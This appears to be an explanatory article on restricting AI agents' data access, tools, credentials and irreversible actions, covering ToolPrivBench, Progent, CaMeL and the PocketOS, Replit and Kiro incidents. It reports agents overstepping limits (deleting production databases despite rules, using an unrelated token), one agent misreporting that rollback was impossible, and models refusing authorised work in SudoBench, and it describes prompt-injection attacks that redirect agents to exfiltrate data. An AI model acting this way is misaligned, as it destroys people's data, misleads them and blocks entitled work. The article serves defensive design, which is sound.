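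Supabase advises keeping agents away from production data, but this is difficult for many of its customers. The company acknowledges that people who build apps alone with AI tools often work directly on the live database and have no separate copy.

Companies that sell or build these assistants can reasonably argue that broad search is their purpose. A Copilot user often doesn't know which folder contains the answer, and a tool that searches one folder at a time would be little better than looking by hand. Evil Martians considered building a narrow tool for each type of question, but expected that useful questions would keep coming up that none of the tools covered.

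Ocean's design suggests that broad search can stay useful when an agent's data access is restricted. Ocean still allowed free-form queries on the tables that were open to everyone, and those tables could answer many of the questions people asked about projects and staffing. But Evil Martians already shared most of its operational data across the company. A hospital or a bank could leave far fewer tables open, so it would lose more of the value of broad search.

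A search assistant that answers only its own user can also keep broad read access if the company removes its ways of sending data out, such as loading images from unknown servers, which its answers rarely need. The invoice assistant can't be restricted this way because it has to write to suppliers. If the finance manager wants to search years of contracts, the company can provide a second assistant that reads the whole archive and can't send anything.

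This arrangement depends heavily on blocking every route by which data could leave, and EchoLeak showed how easy it is to miss one. The company should still stop the agent from reading the material that would do the most damage if it leaked. Office 365 IT Pros recommend Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Hiding the site for a planned merger, for example, would inconvenience the few people working on it but change almost nothing in everyone else's searches.

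### What an output filter still adds

Some confidential data has to stay in the agent's context because the task needs it, and a filter can help protect that data. Filtering is also much easier once access has been narrowed. A reply to one supplier rarely needs to mention another supplier or include a bank account number, so the company can block both with few false alarms. If the agent could read the whole mailbox, the filter would have to recognise confidential material from any of 60,000 messages.

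A filter can also reveal that one of the limits has failed. Evil Martians puts a made-up secret in a table that Ocean should never read, asks Ocean to print the table, and searches the answer for the secret. Ordinary code does the search, so no model has to judge whether the answer contains a leak. The test fails if the secret appears or if Ocean tries to query the table directly, even when the limits block the query.

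Developers can leave such a decoy in place after launch and search for it in tool results, tool calls, links and replies. Finding it proves that a limit has failed. Tool results are the best place to look because the decoy appears there before the model can reword it.

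## Restricting the actions the agent can take

Even with the smaller mailbox, the invoice assistant can still empty the company's bank account and delete its mail. The company could forbid these actions in the prompt or remove the tools and permissions that make them possible.

### Asking a model to hold back

A prompt rule leaves the dangerous tool available, so the rule's value depends on the model's judgment about when to use the tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (June 2026) measured that judgment with a test, ToolPrivBench. Each of the test's 544 scenarios gives a model a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three have ordinary permissions, and the other three are stronger than the task requires, such as an administrator's override that skips the usual validation. Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error on the first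 call and works on the second. A model fails a scenario if it uses a stronger tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

| Model | Failed scenarios, all types | Failed when the stronger tool had administrator-level authority | Failed when the stronger tool affected more users or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
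| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The overall rates here are averages of the paper's rates for five types of excess, weighted by the number of scenarios of each type.

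Temporary errors caused many of the failures. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one run, the small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error and a request to try again, but the model called a different tool that forced the enrolment through and bypassed the usual constraints.

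Yang and colleagues then added a system prompt telling models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. The prompt helped, but less once the ordinary tools began to fail. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) ran the same benchmark on another small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A least-privilege prompt lowered its failure rate only from 45.2% to 41.2%.

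Training a model to choose weaker tools works better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. General safety training doesn't reliably have this effect, evidently because refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing the weaker of two legitimate tools. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

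If the developer had withheld the three stronger tools, every rate in the table would be zero. The models could still have completed the tasks, because each ordinary tool worked on the second call.

### Which tools are available

To withhold a tool, the program around the model must reject any call to it. Deleting the tool's description from the prompt isn't enough, because a model can still output the name of a tool it has not been shown. The company can permanently remove the invoice assistant's delete tool, since no part of the job requires it.

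It's harder to decide about a tool that the agent needs only sometimes. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose making such tools available only at the moment they are needed, a method they call risk-aware causal gating. The developer writes a record for each tool, listing the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. Before each step, a program does the following:

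1. It searches for the cheapest series of tool calls that reaches the user's goal. Each call costs 1 plus a penalty for risk. At the default setting, one high-risk call costs as much as nine low-risk ones, so the program prefers a safe route even if it is several steps longer.
2. It offers the model only the next tool on that route.
3. If that tool is risky and its authorisation is missing, the program withholds it and offers a trusted tool that can establish the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm a recipient.
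4. If no trusted tool can do so, it offers nothing risky and asks for outside help.

If a user asks the agent to summarise an email, the program never offers the agent the sending tool, because summarising doesn't require it. If the user asks for a reply, the program offers the tool only after the recipient has been confirmed.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this on simulated office tasks with an artificial agent that obeys every planted instruction it can. When all 100 or so tools were available, every injection succeeded. When the program chose which tools to offer by usefulness alone, 25% succeeded. With gating, no injections succeeded, and the agent still finished every task. Tests on seven commercial and open-weight models produced the same injection success rates, 25% with selection by usefulness alone and zero with gating.

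The zero is almost guaranteed by the design, since an agent can't call a tool that isn't there, and Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks themselves. The more useful result is that the success rate went back to 25% when they let planted text forge the authorisation. Gating is therefore only as good as the process that establishes authorisation. Their benchmark is lenient about this, since reading an email, for example, is enough to establish approval for deleting it. A company using the method should base authorisation on something an outsider can't trigger.

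### Which arguments each tool accepts

Gating a tool doesn't stop an agent from misusing it once it is available. A payment tool that accepts any account number and any amount is dangerous even if the agent has it for only a minute.

The surest way to restrict a tool's argument is to remove it. If the payment tool looks up the account from the supplier's name, the model cannot specify another account, and nobody has to write a rule about which accounts are acceptable.

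This works for values that software can look up, but it helps much less with prose. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy layer that checks where an action is directed and whether the user's request called for it. On AgentDojo, it blocked 99.3% of the attackers' goals in the banking tasks and 99.2% in the office tasks, but only 75.0% in the Slack tasks and 65.8% in the travel tasks. In the travel tasks, an attacker might want the agent to post a hotel review, which has no suspicious destination. The harm is in the review's wording, which the layer didn't inspect.

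### How narrow and short-lived the credential is

An agent that can run code and find a tool's credential can bypass the tool's restrictions, so the credential itself should permit as little as possible. Its label may not accurately describe what it permits, as with the Railway token in the PocketOS case.

A task-scoped credential permits only what one task requires and expires soon afterwards. When an invoice arrives, a service outside the model could issue the assistant a token for one payment of up to $8,000 to that supplier's recorded account within the next ten minutes. An attacker who stole the token the next day couldn't use it. The token could still be misused within the ten minutes, so its narrow scope matters more than its short lifetime.

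The table shows how these restrictions change the largest loss from one session of the invoice assistant, which handles one supplier. The figures are illustrative, as before.

| Restriction added | What the session can still do | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pay out the whole balance, delete mail, disclose one supplier's messages | $450,250 |
| No delete tool, and a credential that can't delete | Pay out the whole balance, disclose the messages | $400,250 |
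| Payments only to the supplier's recorded account | Pay the whole balance to that supplier, disclose the messages | $400,250 |
| A token for one payment of up to $8,000 | Make one such payment, disclose the messages | $8,250 |

Restricting which account can be paid doesn't change the largest possible loss in one session, but it makes the money much easier to recover, because it would go to a company the user already does business with. Many forged invoices could still lead the service to issue many tokens, so the total loss over many sessions could be far larger.

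### The Kiro outage

An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows how much an agent's permissions can matter. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro change a live system, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

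Amazon replied that the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

Amazon is right about the remedy. If the role had not permitted deletion, the environment would have survived whatever Kiro attempted. But Kiro's choice may also have made the harm more likely, since an engineer with the same role might well have made a smaller repair. A company that gives an agent an employee's role should assume that the agent will sometimes use permissions the employee never would.

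### What a sub-agent inherits

Many agents pass parts of a task to other agents. Each sub-agent should hold only the part of its parent's authority that its subtask needs. The simplest arrangement gives each sub-agent everything its parent has, so every agent that handles any of the work gets full authority. Surapani and colleagues note that in a well-formed system, authority only shrinks with each delegation.

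*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeds even though each agent has its own protection against instructions in tool results. A user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The coordinator gets the records from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. One of the records contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The notification agent trusts the summary because it arrives as part of the coordinator's instructions, so it messages Julie and then emails the outsider.

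Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by changing how the agents communicate. Giving the notification agent only the Slack tool, which was all this task needed, instead of both Slack and email would also have stopped the email.

### When a policy layer really limits authority

A policy layer can enforce all of these restrictions, but it truly limits an agent's authority only under three conditions.

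A check on an action must cover every path to that action, a principle called complete mediation. An agent may be able to make the same change by editing a file as by running a command, so a check on commands alone would miss the edit. An outside test of Claude Code's automatic mode, which relies on a judge rather than fixed rules, found this kind of gap. Tu and Tu report that 36.8% of the actions in that test fell outside what the judge examined.

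The layer must also deny by default, because a list of forbidden tools can't keep up with new ones. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. If the layer uses a list of permitted tools instead, the agent can't use a new tool until the developer adds it.

Finally, the layer must base its decisions on facts it can check, such as an account number or the user's identity. A layer that blocks calls above a set risk score may run as ordinary code, but it has the same trade-off as a guardrail between stopping attacks and allowing acceptable requests. In one configuration, *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* applied such a score to 1,093 adversarial requests and 555 acceptable ones. The strictest threshold stopped 99.9% of the adversarial requests but also refused 89.9% of the acceptable ones.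 The threshold chosen for use refused 4.7% of the acceptable requests but stopped only 74.6% of the adversarial ones.

Standards for this layer are at an early stage. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation and that the standard would extend OWASP's guidance towards enforcement while agents run. The announcement describes the standard's purpose but includes no technical details or test results. A developer who adopts it would still need to check all three conditions on their own system, because a common format for rules can't show whether an agent has a way around them.

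### Progent

A fixed list of permissions suits an agent with one job. If an agent handles many kinds of request, somebody has to write a different list for each. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the list and ordinary code enforces it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Progent works as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request and the available tools, and writes a policy. At first the policy permits only a search for Alice's email. The model has not yet read anything from outside, so an attacker can't influence this step.
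2. Code compares each tool call with the policy. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent gets an explanation and can try something else.
3. After a call, the model may propose a new policy. Alice's list asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
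4. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy permits only calls that the old one already permitted, it takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* permits. An update from *P* to *P′* takes effect without approval only if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the model may propose an update that permits the email tool, but the solver will detect that this expands the set of permitted calls. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, whatever an attacker writes.

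Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack success rates therefore came from the model writing tight policies, not from the solver's guarantee. Keeping the first policy fixed still reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and having a careful person review the policies reduced it to zero. Attacks written with knowledge of Progent and aimed at its policy updates succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks.

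The guarantee also depends on the first policy being sound. If that policy lets the agent email anyone, the solver won't flag an email to an attacker. Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as text that persuades an agent to choose one hotel over another.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions at all. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps, which would apply to the invoice assistant like this:

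1. The privileged model reads the user's request, "pay this week's invoice from Hill & Co.", and writes a short program. The program fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account and makes the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the invoice as a variable, and the privileged model never reads it.
3. To extract the amount, the program passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
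4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from the invoice keeps the invoice's tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses it.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the invoice. The instruction can still change the amount. The policy in the last step is meant to catch this, for example by refusing an amount that comes only from an email.

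Nikolaou and colleagues can also check the whole program before it runs, because it is already written by then. Their system rejects a program that would, for instance, disconnect a computer from the network without first getting approval, and returns it to the model for repair. Checking in advance avoids stopping halfway through a task. The check sometimes blocks safe programs, because it considers paths through a loop that the program could never take.

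Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, even though the researchers switched off its policies and relied only on the separation between planning and data. Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example. When the agents passed outside text through a separate channel that the next planner couldn't read, no attack succeeded.

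Restricting an agent's actions can greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. On a separate test of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under Progent.

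The privileged model has to write a program before seeing the results the program will handle, and weaker models often write one that stops too soon. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs with MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs in which the user's task also failed. The program typically retrieved the information and then ended without doing what the user had asked. A developer should therefore count only the runs that both resist the attack and finish the user's task.

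Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 still resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, so CaMeL's protection probably doesn't justify the lost tasks for a low-stakes agent. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attackers have broken many defences that passed such tests. CaMeL's separation doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which makes it more attractive for an agent that can move money.

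CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version for such agents used 1.88 times as many additional tokens as the unprotected agent, and that fake cookie banners could still mislead it. This can happen because the planner decides in advance what to do if a banner appears, and an attacker can supply the banner.

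### The case for broad access

The strongest objection to all these restrictions is that useful agents need broad access and nobody can predict which parts they will use. A coding agent that investigates a failing test may have to read any file, install a package or query a service that nobody mentioned. The user in the Progent example doesn't know what Alice's list will require. If the agent keeps being blocked, people will stop using it or, worse, give it an administrator's credentials to get around the restrictions.

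The benchmarks suggest that the access an agent needs is more predictable than this. Only 6% of the policy updates in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo runs expanded the agent's access. The policy layer in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* permitted every call needed for 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. But AgentDojo's tasks are short, and the second result comes from replaying the correct calls, so the layer was never tested on an agent that took an unusual but legitimate route. Both results are therefore little evidence about an agent that works on a large codebase for a day.

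Task-by-task permissions also fail in ways that support the objection.

**Vague requests.** *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that works out from the user's request exactly which operations to permit. If a request leaves an important detail to be found later, such as the recipient of a payment, the system blocks it until the agent fills in the detail and submits a precise version. This is safe only if the detail comes from a trustworthy source. An agent that copies an account number from a forged bill could get approval to pay the forger. The policy layer in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* also had trouble with details missing from the request. Five of the six tasks it wrongly refused asked the agent to invite someone to Slack whose email address appeared only on a web page.

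**Badly written policies.** The choice of rules can matter as much as how they are enforced. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies with the same enforcement software on the same AgentDojo tasks. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the other. Policies can also be too loose. Muruaga traced four failures to a dangerous combination of permissions that the policy did not cover. Having a model set the agent's permissions doesn't remove the problem. Tu and Tu cite a benchmark in which leading models given this job withheld access the task needed and granted unnecessary access.

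A model that judges for itself whether a request is authorised can refuse permitted work. *SudoBench* (2026) gave models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, along with information that distinguished them. The models refused about 91% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 54% to 58% of the authorised ones. Some refused because the data sounded sensitive, as with personnel records, even though the agent had permission. Others claimed that an authorisation was missing when the system had not indicated this. A policy layer that compared each request with a list of permissions would not have made these mistakes, which is a good reason to let code decide whenever the facts are available.

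Nobody can write perfect permissions in advance for an open-ended agent, but that isn't a reason to give it every tool at the start. An agent that uses 50 tools in a month may need only three at any one time, and a system like Progent can add the others as needed. Each addition causes a delay and takes somebody's attention. That is reasonable for a payment tool but excessive for a tool that reads a public web page, so developers can permit harmless tools from the start.

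The objection is weak for the invoice assistant, whose job hardly changes from week to week. Even for a coding agent, it justifies less access than it seems to. The agent may need to read and edit an entire codebase, but it can do that on a copy, without credentials for the live system. AWS engineers may have had good reasons to give Kiro wide access to code and settings, but deleting a running environment requires a separate permission that most repairs don't need.

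## Making harmful actions reversible, delayed or capped

Some jobs need a dangerous permission. The invoice assistant has to pay invoices, and an agent that maintains servers may have to delete things. When a company can't remove the permission, it can still limit the damage one wrong action can do by keeping a way to undo the action, delaying it or capping its size. Like narrower access, these measures lower *L*, and they work against mistakes as well as attacks.

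### Which actions someone can undo

People can exactly reverse some harmful actions but can only compensate for others, for example with a refund. The rest are final. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal: someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, whoever wants to undo the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

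| Action | Usual class | What system design can change |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Final if nobody holds another copy | A waiting period or a separate backup makes it reversible |
| Paying money | Compensable if the recipient will refund it, otherwise usually final | A delay lets someone cancel before the money leaves |
| Sending an email | Final on delivery, though a correction can compensate for a wrong statement | A delay lets someone cancel before delivery |
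| Disclosing a secret | Final | Nothing, once an outsider has it |

System designers can make deletion reversible by keeping another copy of the data, but they can't reverse disclosure, because outsiders still know what they read. If an agent leaks a password, the company can change it to limit further damage, but anyone who has already used it keeps what they found.

Payments are harder to classify. *CoAgent*, a 2026 system for running several agents at once, treats payments and external email as unrecoverable. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, a payment is compensable if a known follow-up step reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost. For the invoice assistant, that depends on who receives the money, because a regular supplier will normally return an overpayment or deduct it from the next bill, while a thief will do neither.

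The same action can also fall into different classes on different systems. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of them. Waghmare and Sufi have also published draft ratings for 536 agent tools. Of the 203 tools rated as changing anything, 115 are in the irreversible class. These ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, relying heavily on an AI system's suggestions, he agreed with only 75 and put 67 in a more severe class. Developers should test the undo on their own systems rather than trust a label.

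### Preparing the undo in advance

A database that an agent has deleted can be restored only if someone saved a copy first. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides each tool into three parts. The first saves what the undo will need, which for a database means its structure and all its rows. The second carries out the action, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi add that the system must confirm the copy exists before the action runs. In their tests, when the copy failed, the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

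Rewinding an agent's conversation is no substitute for making its actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which remain when the context is cut back.

For actions that can be compensated for but not undone, developers have borrowed a database technique called the saga. Each step in a task has a compensating step, such as cancelling a booking, and if the task fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) points out that in the agent systems it surveys, nobody can inspect the recovery path until after the action. It is better to find out whether a flight is refundable before the agent books it.

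### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how the company lost its database on Friday 24 April 2026.

The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in the account. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later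 the production database was gone. As far as Crane could tell, the backups that Railway kept on the same volume were gone too.

The agent was given written rules against this. One prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them, and Crane says this fits both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, but the rule's purpose was clear enough, and no software enforced it.

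Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume if they had made it from the dashboard, the web page where they manage their services. But deletions through the API, the interface that other software uses, took effect immediately.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

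In Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the request carried a valid token and the API carried it out, as it would have for any other program. The backups still existed, but the deletion had made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). TechRound reports that Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers began. So the customer spent most of the outage waiting for someone with the access to fix it.

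Crane says Railway's tokens had no scopes and gave full control. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because the scopes Abdelwahab lists, apart from the permissions for third-party apps, restrict where a token works rather than what it can do. Even a token limited to the production project might therefore have been able to delete the production volume.

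Railway also knew about the gap in the undo window. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API call and posted about it in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The reply didn't mention offsite copies. A customer who believed it would have stopped trying to recover the data, so other customers couldn't have planned on a recovery like PocketOS's.

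### What the "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the ways it had broken its rules, including "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane calls this a confession and describes the agent as "on the record". But the model generated this text after the deletion, and a model asked what went wrong is likely to admit fault whatever the cause. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce text in the form of an apology because they echo what people say.

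The explanation could still be accurate. The agent may well have made the deletion call assuming it would affect only staging. To find out, an investigator would need the transcript from before the deletion, with each tool call and its result. The deletion is enough evidence that the prompt rules failed, even without the written reply.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them, deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and his instructions to the agent included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" (Hackaday, 2025). The freeze existed only as text, so the agent still had write access and could run the database command that wiped the data.

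The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Hackaday also reported that Replit had no way to roll back. Both were wrong. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work.

A prompt rule failed in both incidents, but Lemkin could restore his data himself once he ignored the agent, while Crane had to wait for Railway's engineers. Both believed for a while that their data was gone for good. A company should write down its recovery steps and practise them before an incident, because an agent may be wrong about what is recoverable.

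Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and production databases automatically, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode, according to Fortune (2025). Separating the databases is the strongest of the three measures if their credentials are separated too, because an agent working in development then can't reach production data.

Rollback on Replit also discards later edits and database changes, according to the company's documentation, quoted by The Stack. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, a person then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring the old file. This erased the person's work every time. A merge that compared the original with both later versions removed only the agent's edit. If both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision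 to a person. A safer approach is to restore the old data next to the current data and copy across only what is missing.

### Cyera's count of damage without attackers

Famous incidents such as PocketOS and Replit are weak evidence of how often agents cause this kind of damage. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, count 188 incidents in which AI systems directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker. They work for Cyera, a security vendor that benefits if companies worry about agents. They collected 7,246 public reports from incident databases, the press and online forums, covering September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases, of which 188 involved production systems.

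The figures have some problems. Cyera's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and Cyera doesn't explain how that relates to either total. Three incidents each involve a $47,000 bill, so they may be one story counted more than once. Cyera also says PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had restored it a month before the post was published. Some incidents, such as many robotaxis stopping at once, have little to do with agents that call tools.

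The figure of 188 is a rough count of published stories. We can't calculate an incident rate from it, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many companies didn't disclose incidents. The breakdown is more useful than the total. Of the 137 cases of actual damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, more than any other type, and deletion is the harm that better design can most easily make reversible.

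### Delayed deletion on every path

With delayed deletion, a system hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway now applies its 48-hour waiting period to volumes deleted through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the volumes' backups.

The delay has to cover every operation that can destroy the data. In May 2026, after Railway's change, a customer reported in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. The reply on Railway's support forum was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that if the customer had wiped it instead, there was "no path forward". Developers should include in the access inventory every call that can delete, wipe, overwrite or replace each store of data. They should also include any call that shortens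 the waiting period, because an agent that can set it to zero can then delete data permanently without delay.

An undo window can also expire before anyone notices the deletion. Crane noticed at once, so 48 hours would have been enough. But if an agent deleted last year's tax records on a Friday afternoon, the window would close on Sunday afternoon, probably before anyone had looked for them. Railway emails the customer a restoration link, which helps only if someone reads it, and an agent that manages the mailbox might file it away. Records that people open only once a month should have an undo window longer than a month. Longer windows use more storage and can conflict with a duty to erase personal data on request, so a company may want different windows for different data.

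### Staged changes

Another way to delay a harmful action is to hold changes in a list until someone deploys them. On Railway, for example, turning off continuous archiving for an ordinary single-server database also deletes the archive. Railway puts both changes in a list first, so the user can remove the deletion and keep the rest.

Staging wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the API call bypassed it. Staging also does little if the agent's own credential can deploy the staged changes, since the agent then needs only one more call. A reviewer can easily miss one deletion among forty harmless changes, so the list of changes should show deletions first.

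### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach.

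Railway's customer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns that wiping a volume still deletes all of its backups. It recommends exporting the database on a schedule to separate storage. Its example creates that storage in the same project, but the guide also allows storage outside Railway. Outside storage is safer because an agent with an account-wide token could probably delete anything in the account. The backup job's key should allow adding new copies but not deleting or overwriting old ones, in case an agent finds that key too.

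Backups can also fail. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Alexander Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

Restoring a backup is the only way to know whether it works. Railway's guide suggests restoring it to a scratch database, comparing the number of rows in each table with production and checking some recent records. Whoever runs the test should record how long the restoration took and how old the backup was.

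Those two numbers give an estimate of a deletion's cost. If restoration takes *T* days, each day of outage costs *c*, the copy is *A* days old, and re-entering one day's records costs *v*, the total is about *cT* + *vA*. With *c* = $1,000 and *v* = $300, a day-old copy that takes six hours to restore costs $250 + $300 = $550. A 90-day-old copy that takes two days costs $2,000 + $27,000 = $29,000. Most of the difference here comes from the age of the copy, not the speed of restoration, so more frequent backups would be the better investment.

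### Rate and spending caps

A cap limits how much an agent can do in a given period. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged September 2026 case in which Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second. Cross reports that the user had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows link between folders led it into the real project. A cap of 20 deletions a minute would have allowed only about 40 deletions in those 103 seconds, and the first refused deletion could have alerted the user.

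Spending caps work the same way. In one of Cyera's cases, a coding agent kept retrying a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours. The cap has to stop the spending, because an alert sent on a Saturday night may go unread until Monday.

A cap on the number of calls would not have protected PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage. A useful cap limits how much agents can destroy or spend, so deleting a volume would count as deleting everything on it. The cap also has to cover all of a company's agents together, because if each agent had its own cap, ten agents would have ten times the allowance. The count must be kept where no agent can reset it.

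### A payment cap and delay for the invoice assistant

Each session of the invoice assistant can now make one payment of up to $8,000 to one supplier's recorded account. But a batch of bad invoices could start a session for each of the 80 suppliers. Eighty payments at the limit would total $640,000, more than the $400,000 in the bank.

Suppose the company usually pays out about $8,000 a working day and rarely more than $20,000. It sets a cap of $24,000 a day across all suppliers. It also has the payment service hold every payment for two working days, during which anyone in the finance team can cancel it.

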